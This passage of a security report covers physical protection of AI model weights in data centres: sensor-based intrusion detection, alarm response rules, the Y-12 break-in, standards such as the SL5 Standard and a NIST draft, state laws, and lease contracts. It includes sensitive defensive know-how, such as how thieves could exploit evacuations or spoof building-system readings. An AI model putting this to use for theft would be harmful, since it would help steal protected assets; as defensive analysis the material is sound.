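The law is strictest on biometrics. Illinois law usually doesn't treat ordinary footage of a face as biometric data, but it does cover scans of the face's geometry, so running face recognition on the floor cameras can trigger the state's consent rules. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan could count as a separate violation, which would have made damages enormous for staff who pass a scanner several times a day. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

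Under European rules, employers must show that they need biometrics. In February 2024 the UK's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers, because the company hadn't shown why it couldn't use cards or fobs instead. An operator guarding model weights has a stronger reason than a leisure centre, but must still justify biometrics at each door. Fingerprint scans at the racks that hold the weights are easier to justify than face recognition in the canteen corridor. Consent is a weak legal basis in Europe because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. The EU's AI Act also bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which rules out most products that claim to identify insiders by their nervousness.

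An audio recording of the witness reading out each step would be useful evidence, but California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. An operator can switch the microphones off, or obtain written consent and record only at an open rack.

Workers' representatives often have a say as well. German employers need their works council's consent to introduce technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour, and US employers generally have to bargain with a union before installing hidden cameras. Visible cameras at the racks, with written limits on who may view the footage and why, are easier to agree on. Unlike hidden cameras, they may also deter thieves.

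## Environmental alarms as security signals

A data hall has many sensors installed to protect the machines from overheating, flooding and fire. They measure temperature, humidity, air pressure, smoke, leaks, vibration and power draw. People disturb these readings when they open doors, move panels or unplug equipment, so the sensors also provide a record of activity that doesn't depend on badges or cameras.

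### How people change the readings

*SeniorSentry*, a study of sensors for older people's homes, treats it as well known that human presence changes the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide level of an enclosed space. In a data hall the machines drown out most of this. It takes about 1,200 joules to warm a cubic metre of air by one degree, so air passing through a rack warms by:

temperature rise = heat in watts ÷ (1,200 × airflow in cubic metres per second)

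Many temperature sensors can detect that someone has left a panel off or a door open, but not the person's body heat. A 20-kilowatt rack with an airflow of 1.5 cubic metres per second warms the air by about 11°C. A technician's body gives off perhaps 120 watts, which would warm the same air by less than 0.07°C, and many sensors are accurate only to about half a degree.

Carbon dioxide is more promising because servers don't produce any. A person at rest breathes out about 20 litres an hour. In a hall of 5,000 cubic metres, that adds 4 parts per million an hour, too little for an ordinary sensor to detect. In a closed 50-cubic-metre store for failed drives, it adds 400 parts per million in an hour, roughly doubling the normal level.

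| Signal | Ordinary cause | Possible security meaning | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at one rack | Failed fan, missing panel | Someone has opened the rack or blocked its airflow | Neighbouring racks, then work orders |
| Humidity | Weather, faulty humidifier | An open outside door or a hole in the wall | Door sensors |
| Air pressure | Clogged filter, fan changing speed | A door held open, or an opening in a duct | Door sensors and cameras |
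| Smoke | Overheated part, dust from drilling | Cutting or soldering, or a staged evacuation | Treat it as a fire |
| Water or coolant | Worn seal, condensation | Someone has opened a connection or damaged a pipe | Flow and pressure at the rack |
| Vibration | Pumps, traffic, nearby building work | Drilling, or someone forcing a rack | Cameras on both sides of the rack |
| Power draw | Failed power supply, change in workload | Someone has removed a server or added equipment | Server logs |

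A small device plugged into a server doesn't show up in the power readings. A basic USB port supplies up to 2.5 watts, 0.25% of the draw of a one-kilowatt server, and the server's workload changes its draw by far more than that. The server's log of connected devices is a much better place to look for a planted device.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well environmental sensors detect intruders in a data hall. In the closest experiment, conducted in houses, Patel, Reynolds and Abowd detected people moving between rooms from a single point in the ventilation system by sensing the brief disturbance in airflow when someone passed through a doorway (*Detecting Human Movement by Differential Air Pressure Sensing in HVAC System Ductwork*, 2008). A data hall has much stronger fans and few doorways, so the method may not work there.

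Research in real data centres has had other aims. Vigoya, Fernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Annotated Dataset for Anomaly Detection in a Data Center with IoT Sensors*, used temperature readings from a real site's refrigeration units, but the anomalies they labelled were in network traffic. *Cloud–Edge Collaborative Hardware Sensing with Dynamic Reliability Estimation* comes closer by putting two years of cabinet temperature, humidity and power readings, alarms and maintenance records from a bank's two data centres on a common clock. An operator looking for intruders would need to combine the same kinds of records, but the study is about IT operations.

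The case for using these sensors therefore rests on physics and on the low cost of using equipment that is already installed. They are best used as a second signal alongside rack locks and cameras. An operator can measure their value by having colleagues open racks, prop doors and remove panels at unannounced times, then counting how many of these acts the sensors detect.

### Liquid-cooled racks

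The densest AI racks are cooled by liquid because air can't remove the heat fast enough. Pipes at the back of the rack supply each server through couplings that close automatically when a technician disconnects them.

Take a 100-kilowatt rack that warms its water by 10°C. Each litre of water absorbs about 4,186 joules per degree, so the rack needs:

100,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.4 litres per second, or about 143 litres per minute

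If 20 identical servers share a rack's coolant flow, disconnecting one removes about seven litres per minute, or 5% of the total. Depending on how the pump is controlled, the flow through the rack falls or the pressure rises. A meter on each rack can record the change to the second, and staff can compare the time with the work order.

Leak sensors are less useful for this purpose. Good couplings lose only a few drops when disconnected, so a technician can remove a server without wetting the sensor cable beneath it. The cable is more likely to detect a careless thief or a saboteur. Flow meters also miss the simplest theft, because storage drives on many servers slide out of the front without disconnecting the coolant lines.

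If a leak alarm automatically cuts power to a rack, someone can shut down 100 kilowatts of computing with a cup of water. The cut-off is still worth having, because real leaks damage equipment and endanger people, but it should affect as few racks as possible. Staff should also check whether the liquid is coolant, since many coolants contain dye or additives that tap water doesn't.

### One alarm from start to finish

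At 02:14 in a hypothetical data hall, the air entering rack E09 reaches 31°C, five degrees warmer than at the racks on either side. The security officer and the remote operations team respond together.

1. The remote team compares the reading with the temperature sensors inside the servers. They agree, so the rack is hot and the wall sensor is working. Because the neighbouring racks are normal, the cause is probably at E09.
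2. The officer looks for an open work order and finds none. Two technicians replaced a server there earlier and closed the job at 01:20.
3. The officer checks the rack's door sensor, which reports a closed door, and then the cameras. There is no smoke and nobody in the aisle. The temperature began to rise at 01:25, so the officer also watches the footage from before then. If it showed an unknown person at the rack, the remote team would withdraw the rack's decryption keys immediately.
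4. The dispatcher opens an inspection order and sends two technicians who didn't do the earlier repair, since people shouldn't inspect their own work.
5. The pair find an empty slot with no blanking panel, the plate that stops hot exhaust air from flowing back to the front. They look inside the slot for anything that doesn't belong there and compare the serial numbers of the server and its drives with the inventory.
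6. They fit a new panel. Within ten minutes the air is back to 26°C, which confirms the cause.
7. The officer records the readings, the checks, the people involved and the cause, and closes the event. The earlier pair still have to explain the missing panel.

Fitting the panel and watching the temperature fall is the most important step. A tired officer could have blamed a faulty fan at 02:20 and gone back to other work. If the new panel had made no difference, the event would have stayed open.

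### Unexplained alarms stay open

An unexplained environmental alarm should remain a security event until someone finds its cause. This rule is adapted from the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the technical manual for classified rooms governed by ICD 705, which requires guards to treat every intrusion alarm as an unauthorised entry until someone resolves it. A cleared person must inspect the room and determine the cause before resetting the system, and the site must switch off any automatic reset.

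Most environmental alarms reset automatically. A temperature alarm clears when the rack cools, so if someone opens a rack for ten minutes and closes it again, the screen may show nothing by the time anyone looks. Keeping the alarm on display after the rack cools prevents this, but the operator has to do some extra inspections.

The manual applies the rule only to intrusion systems, which it keeps separate from fire, smoke and water systems. This prevents a fault in the leak detector, for example, from affecting the intrusion alarm. An operator can keep the systems separate and still compare copies of their records, as with badge and camera data.

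Some alarms will never be explained, and a site needs a way to handle them that doesn't tempt staff to invent a cause. After two staff members have inspected the machine, checked the inventory and replaced the sensor, a security manager could mark the event "cause not found" and stop active work on it. Another unexplained alarm at the same rack would reopen the earlier case.

### How quickly guards must arrive

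Thiergart and colleagues take their response times for intrusion alarms from ICD 705. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if protected material is in open storage (outside approved safes) and 15 minutes if it is in closed storage (locked in such safes). A working data hall is open storage because its drives are in racks.

The SL5 Standard's five-minute limit for responding to an alarm is stricter than the original rule would be for the same building. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) refers to federal regulations on Top Secret information. For open storage, those regulations, as published on the US government website eCFR, allow 15 minutes if the area has "security-in-depth" and five if it doesn't. Security-in-depth means outer layers, such as fences and guarded corridors, that make early detection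 of an intruder more likely. The SL5 Standard requires such layers, so the regulations would allow 15 minutes.

At one gigabyte per second, a thief who is already connected to a machine can copy 300 gigabytes in 5 minutes and 900 in 15. A 5-minute limit would therefore interrupt the copying of a one-terabyte model about a third of the way through, while a 15-minute limit would let the thief nearly finish. Neither limit is short enough to stop someone from pulling out a drive, though guards may still catch that person before they leave the building.

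The manual also allows a cleared person 60 minutes, or another time that the approving authority accepts, to arrive for the inspection while guards secure the room. A data hall can divide the response in the same way, with guards going to the doors at once and two technicians who know the machines following to find the cause. Applying the five-minute limit to every warm rack would exhaust the guards, so the operator could reserve it for alarms that come with a second signal, such as an open door or a dark camera.

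### When an alarm opens the doors

Environmental alarms can also help an attacker. A fire alarm empties the hall of witnesses, brings in strangers and may release the locks. A thief could use the confusion to open a rack, leave without a search, or come in through a door that others are leaving by.

People must be able to get out at once, and no security measure may delay them. The same rule applies to the most secret rooms, because the Intelligence Community's standard requires them to comply with fire and life-safety codes. In some halls the fire system releases carbon dioxide, which can kill, or another gas that lowers the oxygen level. A technician who hears the warning should leave without stopping to close an open rack.

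The operator can still make an evacuation less useful to a thief, mostly by acting outside the doors and after everyone is safe.

Emergency doors can open freely from the inside and have no handle outside. The manual for classified rooms requires alarms on these doors to stay active 24 hours a day, even when staff have switched off the rest of the intrusion system. A guard stands at a safe distance from each exit, keeps other people out and notes what those leaving are carrying, but doesn't stop them. Any search happens later at the assembly point. Injured people go straight to an ambulance.

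At the assembly point, staff have to check everyone by name against the entry records, because a simple headcount could include a stranger and miss that someone is absent. If the records list 34 people and only 33 of them are there, the missing person may be hiding inside, but staff have to assume that the person is hurt and tell the fire crew.

Fire crews, like paramedics, go in without waiting for an escort. If the room is smoky, an escort may get only as far as the door, and the crew's commander decides whether anyone may go further. Cameras on backup power can record what the escort can't see from there.

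The remote team can protect the weights without sending anyone inside. During an evacuation, only the fire crew has a reason to open a rack, so software can withdraw a rack's encryption keys as soon as its door opens. Withdrawing the keys for the whole site would protect the weights better, but with 100,000 accelerators at the $2.50 an hour each assumed earlier, it would cost $250,000 for every idle hour. Anyone who could set off a smoke detector could cause that loss.

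Once the fire commander declares the hall safe, staff sweep it in pairs before normal work resumes. They look for people, open racks, wedged doors and objects that weren't there before. If checking the front and back of a rack takes 30 seconds, one pair needs 200 minutes for 400 racks and four pairs need 50. If 80 of the racks hold model weights, the four pairs can check those first, in ten minutes. Meanwhile, the remote team queries every server for its drives' serial numbers. Staff then check by hand any server that doesn't respond or whose serial numbers have changed, and count the spare and failed drives, which the query misses because they aren't connected.

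Someone should also find out who or what set off the alarm. Staff must never fear punishment for pulling a fire alarm in good faith, since people could die if they hesitate. But if the same person has been near the source of three unexplained alarms, an investigator has reason to look further.

The manual requires every site to hold a drill at least once a year and to write an emergency plan that covers fire, intrusion system failures and how to admit emergency crews. A data hall's drill should include the headcount and the sweep as well as the evacuation. An observer can test the checks by hiding a marked dummy drive in a colleague's bag.

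### The Y-12 break-in

Alarms work only if people respond to them. Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. One of them was an 82-year-old nun, according to the American Institute of Physics. They defaced the outside of the building but didn't get in.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that sensors detected the protesters who broke into the site. Guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but didn't promptly send anyone. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera, which site rules didn't allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been out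 of service for about six months. When the protesters hammered on the wall, officers took them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without notice.

False alarms had probably made the officers less alert. A senior security official told the inspectors that these alarms, along with heavy reliance on patrols to compensate for broken equipment, may have led to complacency. Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported from congressional hearings that animals had set off many of the alarms, which may have "numbed" the guards. No one measured this effect. The inspectors also blamed poor maintenance, confused rules and divided management.

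The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) examined a $50 million alarm system upgrade that kept many of the old sensors and wiring cabinets. The new system was more sensitive, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when it went into service. Over 27 months, these alarms made up more than 35% of those that operators handled. Operators said the distraction made them less efficient. Before the changeover, users had listed almost 200 faults in the system's maps and labels, 36 of them critical, but managers postponed fixing them until the system was running.

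Y-12's sensors were outdoors, where deer and weather set them off, so its alarm rate doesn't predict a data hall's. But a data hall has far more sensors, and harmless events can set those off too. Guards there could also mistake an intruder's hammering for maintenance, as they did at Y-12, unless they can check that night's work orders.

### Tuning the alarms

If 1,000 racks each report their temperature once a minute, they produce 1,440,000 readings a day. If harmless variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a small change in the alarm threshold greatly changes the number of false alarms.

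| Alarm when a rack is warmer than usual by | False alarms a day |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C (3 standard deviations) | About 1,900 |
| 2.0°C (4 standard deviations) | About 46 |
| 2.5°C (5 standard deviations) | About 0.4 |

The manual for classified rooms allows one false alarm per 30 days in each separately controlled part of an intrusion system. If each row of 20 racks counted as one part, the 50 rows would be allowed 50 false alarms in 30 days, or fewer than two a day. Only the highest threshold would meet this limit. That threshold would still detect the missing panel at E09, but not a smaller disturbance. Real temperatures jump more often than a bell curve predicts, so a site has to set its thresholds from its own records.

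Raising the threshold is the crudest way to reduce nuisance alarms. An operator can often prevent more of them by repairing the few sensors that cause most of the problem, comparing each rack with its neighbours so that a warm afternoon doesn't trigger the whole row, and requiring a temperature reading to stay high for several minutes before the alarm sounds. Smoke and leak alarms should not have this delay.

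Staff will also want to switch sensors off during maintenance, which would give a thief a good time to act. It is better to leave them on and attach the work order to the alarm. Software can then close the alarm if the reading matches the job. For example, an order to replace a server explains a 5% fall in coolant flow, but not a 10% fall. When staff have to disable a sensor, a good model is the manual's rules for intrusion sensors, which require the monitoring screen to show that the sensor is off for as long as it stays off and the system to record that it was disabled.

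Tests have to cover every step from the sensor to the person who responds. At Y-12, staff had checked only that each device was sending a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders at the first fence. In a data hall, a tester can hold a warm pack against a temperature sensor or drip water on a leak cable, then time how long someone takes to arrive.

### Falsified readings from building systems

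The readings often pass through a building-management system, the computers that control cooling, power and ventilation. An attacker who takes over these computers can hide a real change, report a false one to draw guards to the wrong end of the building, or do damage directly. Stuxnet, the malware used at Natanz, played back normal readings to the operators while it made the centrifuges fail.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024) covers intrusion, fire and other environmental events in one security standard, but the computers behind the sensors need protection too. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of common standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that attacks on such equipment matter more when the adversary is a capable state. US guidance specific to AI data centres is still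 being developed. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft excludes the building, its staff and the systems that manage power and cooling, which it says a "correlative initiative" will cover.

One way to detect false readings is to compare sensors whose measurements are physically related. *Detection of Cyber-Physical Faults and Intrusions from Physical Correlations* (2016) analysed temperatures, airflows and valve positions from about 900 sensors in an office building's air conditioning. These quantities affect one another, so a reading that breaks their usual relationship suggests a fault or an intrusion. The researchers also staged simple intrusions on some of the devices to find the method's limits.

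A data hall suits such checks because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat. In the liquid-cooled rack above, power meters should show about 100 kilowatts when the coolant carries away about 100 kilowatts of heat. Suppose an attacker halves the flow but makes the building system keep reporting 143 litres per minute and a 10°C rise. The two totals still match, but the chips get hotter, and the servers' own sensors record it. To hide the change, the attacker would also have to falsify the servers' records.

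The comparison can detect only large changes. If the meters are accurate to 5%, it can't detect a discrepancy smaller than about five kilowatts, so it can expose an attack on the cooling but not the theft of a drive.

The operator can also make the building system harder to take over. The manual for classified rooms tells sites to list every outside connection to the systems that serve the room, including remote monitoring and control, and how each one is protected. Cooling vendors often want a permanent connection so they can diagnose faults remotely. The operator can keep that connection off until a work order calls for it, require two people to approve changes to temperature limits, and send readings out over a one-way link. Simple switches that shut down overheating equipment should work independently of the building system, so an attacker who controls the system's software can't disable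 them.

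## Standards, company commitments and rented data centres

An AI company that wanted to adopt every control described so far would have to collect them from several documents, most of which it isn't required to follow.

### What the main documents ask for

| | ISO/IEC 22237-6 | NIST SP 800-53, high baseline | ICD 705 | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts | For anyone without their own authorisation for the most protected areas | For visitors, in circumstances the site defines | For anyone without the right clearance and briefing | For everyone below SenL-5 |
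| Two people | Left to the operator | Not included | Left to the programme that uses the room | At all times in a Red Zone |
| Devices | Left to the operator | Limits on removable media, and records of equipment going in and out | Personal electronics only with approval | No wireless devices |
| Cameras | Matched to the area's protection class | Surveillance equipment, but no duty to keep recordings | Optional, to supplement other measures | No rule of its own |
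| Alarms | Matched to the area's protection class | Intrusion alarms | Intrusion alarms, with limits on response time | The same limits as ICD 705 |
| Binding on | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | US federal agencies, and contractors whose contracts require it | US intelligence agencies and their contractors | Nobody |
| Who checks | A private certifier, if the operator hires one | Independent assessors | A government official | The company's own security chief or site manager |

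A baseline is a set of controls from its catalogue that NIST recommends as a starting point. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists PE-3, the control that includes visitor escorts, in all three baselines, so even a low-impact federal system needs some escorting. But the high baseline leaves out most of the rules that require a second person. In NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, no baseline includes two-person approval for deleting logs, changing a system's configuration or destroying backups. The high baseline includes penetration tests, but not attempts to get past the doors and guards. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* counts 370 controls in the high baseline, and a company can meet them all while letting technicians work on racks alone.

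RAND's benchmarks for SL3 to SL5 aren't in the table because they are example security systems for each level, not clauses that a site can pass or fail. When RAND extended the levels to research ideas, it called the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Companies don't have to meet the benchmarks and nobody checks whether they do, so a company can say it is "at SL3" without any outside body agreeing on what that means for the floor. RAND may be changing this, as the agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop lists a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard". A standard for SL3 would be useful to more companies than one for SL5, since SL3 is the first level that covers insiders.

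### The SL5 Standard as a document

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its core team leads about 100 technical contributors, including engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and people from colocation firms, which rent out space in data centres. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard as version 0.1, dated March 2026 and updated on 4 June. As of early December, the task force doesn't appear to have published a later version.

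The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. Adding shielded walls to a working data hall, for example, would take far longer than writing a rule about phones.

The document's set of additions to NIST's catalogue, known as an overlay, is still incomplete. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the June web edition covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's 20 families. The March draft has no controls from the families on maintenance, storage media or audit logs, which contain many of the rules for repair staff, failed drives and record matching. Its physical family has three controls, covering unescorted access, vestibules and stray signals.

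Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. They plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. Until then, a company that followed only the published text would have two people at every rack but no rule for handling the drives they remove.

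The paper also leaves open how useful self-certification is, whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that several Red Zones share. If a rack is enough for a Weight Enclave, everyone who works in the hall can stand next to the weights, and protecting them depends mainly on the rack's lock.

The parts of ICD 705 that apply depend on the threats a company wants to stop, so two sites could certify themselves and still have different walls. Outsiders would learn more from a certificate that named the threats the site had chosen.

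Either the government or an industry body could provide independent checks. RAND describes four ways to get AI companies to meet security standards: the government enforces them on high-risk developers, the government authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium certifies companies, or companies regulate themselves with more government help. The SL5 Standard is now closest to self-regulation. Certification by a consortium would be a stronger check, but rivals may not want to show each other their defences, so the consortium would probably need inspectors who work for none of them.

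### NIST's draft and the gap analysis

The US government's nearest equivalent is Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published on 27 July 2026 as SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the draft implements the call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The comment period closed on 25 September. As of early December, neither a final version nor a collection of the comments appears to be public.

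Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a "critical risk" and count contractors, administrators and autonomous AI agents among them. They recommend mostly technical remedies, including close monitoring, confidential computing and "zero trust", in which systems check every request, even those from inside the network. They also want a person to give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

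These remedies do not cover who should accompany a technician, because the draft leaves the building and its staff to a separate project. A company could therefore follow all of the draft's advice on insiders and still let a cleaner into the data hall alone. The draft is also voluntary for private companies.

Work on physical security rules has begun. NIST's July workshop included a session on construction and personnel security, and a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 Standard, on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres. The agenda gives only titles, with no details of what the rules will require.

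The Foundation for American Innovation's February 2026 gap analysis reviewed widely used standards from NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and others, and found that none of the most common ones was designed for AI training. Companies therefore either treat an AI site as an ordinary data centre or improvise. The analysis recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding what is missing, an approach close to the SL5 Task Force's.

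Most of the gaps it lists concern accelerators, internal networks, firmware and checkpoints. Its main criticism of physical security is that ordinary standards rarely do enough about stray signals. This suggests that floor procedures need fewer new ideas than the rest of AI security, since escorting a visitor works the same way around accelerators as around a bank's servers. Companies have not agreed on which of the existing optional controls should be compulsory.

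IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report with input from 21 experts, proposes a security standard introduced in phases, starting with current best practice. Governments could then make compliance a condition for purchases or exports, and companies could use it to demonstrate their security to insurers and customers. Escorts, drive counts and rules on keeping footage would fit the first phase, because many sites already know how to carry them out.

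### What the companies publish

AI developers tend to publish more about software access to model weights than about physical access to the hardware that stores them. Cloud companies publish more about physical controls, such as doors and cameras. Both revise their documents often, so the details below may have changed since the dates given.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it protected its most capable model with more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and limits on outbound bandwidth. Its policy at the time did not cover threats from "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had or could request access to systems that process weights. The policy probably covered threats from a cleaner but might not have covered those from a technician who serviced these systems. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

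OpenAI has described floor controls in more detail, but as a proposal. In a May 2024 post on secure infrastructure, it said it expected AI data centres to need two-person rules, round-the-clock monitoring, data destruction, and bans on carrying data-bearing devices in or out. It also suggested research into systems that would wipe data after a suspected intrusion. OpenAI addressed the post to the industry and the government, and didn't say in it which of these measures its own sites had.

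Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. This is a clear target, but RAND's benchmarks are vague about controls on the data-centre floor. Google is more concrete on its data-centre pages, where it says that fewer than 1% of employees ever enter a data centre. It has also published the rack controls and drive checks covered earlier.

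Microsoft says that people pass through a full-body metal detector when they enter and leave the floor of its cloud data centres, that they may take in only approved devices, and that cameras cover the front and back of every rack. Amazon says that its staff escort visitors, that access expires after a set time, and that cameras record the entrances to server rooms. Meta's 2025 framework commits the company to restricting its riskiest models to a small group of experts and protecting those models from theft as far as practicable, but it doesn't cover how Meta runs its data halls.

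The SL5 Standard thanks security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The acknowledgement also doesn't commit either company to adopting the standard.

A company that publishes nothing about its data centre floor may still have strict rules, and it has good reason to keep details such as patrol times and camera positions from attackers. But it could safely publish the rules staff must follow and how often they followed them in tests. For example, customers would learn more from "Technicians work in pairs on hardware that stores model weights, and testers found no exceptions in 200 unannounced checks" than from a list of technologies, and an attacker would learn little from it.

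### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law explicitly covers insiders but lets each company choose the method. A paragraph about access controls could be enough to comply, and a company may redact details to protect its security.

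The law also penalises companies that make false statements about following their frameworks. This is a useful check, but it discourages specific promises. If a company promises to escort every vendor and sometimes doesn't, it takes a legal risk it could have avoided by promising "appropriate physical safeguards".

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than its duty to describe security. Developers must report the theft of weights only when the theft results in death or injury. If a technician sold a copy of the weights to a foreign state that used it quietly for research, the developer might never have to report the theft.

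New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law. It requires developers to publish a framework, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. Illinois adds a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors compare a company's practice with its own framework, they will look at the data hall only when the framework makes a claim about it. None of the three laws appears to set specific rules on escorts, working in pairs or cameras.

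American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the US government hasn't designated data centres as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or coordinating with the industry.

### When someone else runs the building

Many AI developers don't own the buildings where their models run. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the buildings and Oracle runs the computers that OpenAI uses. An AI developer in this position doesn't employ most of the people on the floor and may not know their names. It can't dismiss a careless guard or choose who replaces a fan.

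Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in data centres that several customers share. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants to protect the site from malicious code a customer might run. Protecting one party can expose another. If the operator inspects a customer's machines for malicious code, it may see the weights. If a developer gets all the camera footage, it will see other customers' staff and equipment.

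Commercial versions of confidential computing, the usual technical safeguard, don't protect against physical attacks, so the developer still has to care who opens the servers.

In a shared hall, a customer often rents a cage, a section of the floor behind mesh walls. A cage stops people from wandering up to a rack if the mesh reaches the structural floor and ceiling, but it doesn't stop someone in the next aisle from photographing labels or picking up radio signals. The SL5 Standard requires the walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone to form a continuous barrier that muffles speech and blocks radio signals, so a cage can't qualify, and a developer that wants SL5 needs at least its own room.

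Landlords also sell "remote hands", a service in which their technicians repair the customer's machines. The developer doesn't need to keep its own staff nearby, but the landlord's employees have a reason to open the racks. Under the SL5 Standard, each of those employees would need SenL-5 or an escort who has it. The developer would have to vet another company's staff to its highest tier or post its own people at the site, which would remove most of the saving.

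### What to put in the contract

A developer has the most influence before it signs the lease, especially if it is renting a whole building. The landlord then has no other tenants to consider and may let the developer choose the guards.

| Subject | What the contract could require | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| People | The landlord names everyone who can enter, and they meet the developer's vetting rules | The developer vets its own staff while strangers hold keys |
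| Subcontractors | Guards, cleaners and repair firms follow the same rules | The landlord complies but its cleaning company doesn't |
| Landlord's entry | Notice and an escort, except in emergencies, which the landlord reports the same day | Someone enters for a routine inspection when nobody is watching |
| Records | A live copy of badge events, and footage within 24 hours | The landlord deletes the footage while lawyers discuss access |
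| Testing | Unannounced inspections and entry tests | The developer inspects a site that has prepared for the visit |
| Remedies | The developer can bar a person at once and leave after a serious breach | The developer gets a small refund and has to stay |

The clause on subcontractors follows SR-3(3), a control in NIST's catalogue which extends the main contractor's security duties to its subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues include this control for the hardware supply chain and want companies to look as far as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. The control makes just as much sense for a guard company that hires temporary staff from an agency.

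For a developer that rents a data centre, compensation after a breach is a poor substitute for control. Landlords usually cap it, often at a number of months' rent. If rent is $10 million a month and the cap is twelve months' rent, a developer whose $1 billion model is stolen could recover at most $120 million, or 12% of the model's value. The payment would not get the weights back. The developer should therefore give up money in the negotiation before it gives up the right to inspect.

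### Audits, footage and logs

Landlords commonly answer customers' security questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the controls the landlord has described. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

A landlord can exclude subcontractors from even a good Type 2 report, and the report usually lists controls that customers have to operate themselves. If the guards work for an excluded subcontractor and the customer is responsible for the cage lock, the report gives little evidence of who can reach the rack.

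Auditors also work from samples. Suppose the landlord admits 10,000 visitors a year and fails to escort 50 of them, or 0.5%. If an auditor examines 25 visits, the chance of including at least one of the failures is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^25 ≈ 12%

The report would therefore probably record no exceptions. A developer that receives the badge events for its own doors can instead check every visit against its work orders, as an operator would in its own building.

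The landlord may refuse to hand over footage that shows other customers. The simplest solution is for the developer to install its own cameras inside its cage or room and send the footage to its own storage. It then needs the landlord's footage only for corridors and entrances, and the landlord can export just those clips. Google says that in other companies' data centres it adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors to the operator's.

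A live copy of the landlord's badge records also protects against tampering, because the two copies will no longer match if someone at the landlord later deletes an entry. A developer that has to ask for the records after an incident gets a version that may already have been altered.

The developer and the landlord each need a named contact who can be reached at any hour. The guards work for the landlord, so the developer can't send them itself when its software flags an open rack at 4 a.m. The contract should specify how quickly the guards will respond, and the developer should test this at night.

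### Strict rules now or later

The strongest argument for acting now is that buildings take years to plan and construct. A company that wants a shielded room in 2029 has to include it in the plans architects are drawing today. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI will also help attackers who have fewer resources than a state.

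Some of the technology for SL5 seems to be ready. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can now use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running finished models. Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one because fewer people need to change the software, so the paper doesn't show that a company could train its next model under the same rules.

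The main objection is that strict security slows research, and a company that falls behind a less careful rival hasn't made anyone safer. The SL5 Standard gives this objection some support because it bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves and requires everything that runs there to pass testing and carry a digital signature. Its rule that large transfers travel on physical drives might also make training across several sites infeasible. The standard includes speculation about sites that exchange updates on drives once a day.

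But these restrictions affect researchers, while the rules for the floor mostly affect technicians. In the earlier staffing example, having technicians work in pairs on every repair cost about $2.1 million a year, including lost computing. A company could reasonably reject the ban on interactive coding and still adopt escorts and two-person repairs.

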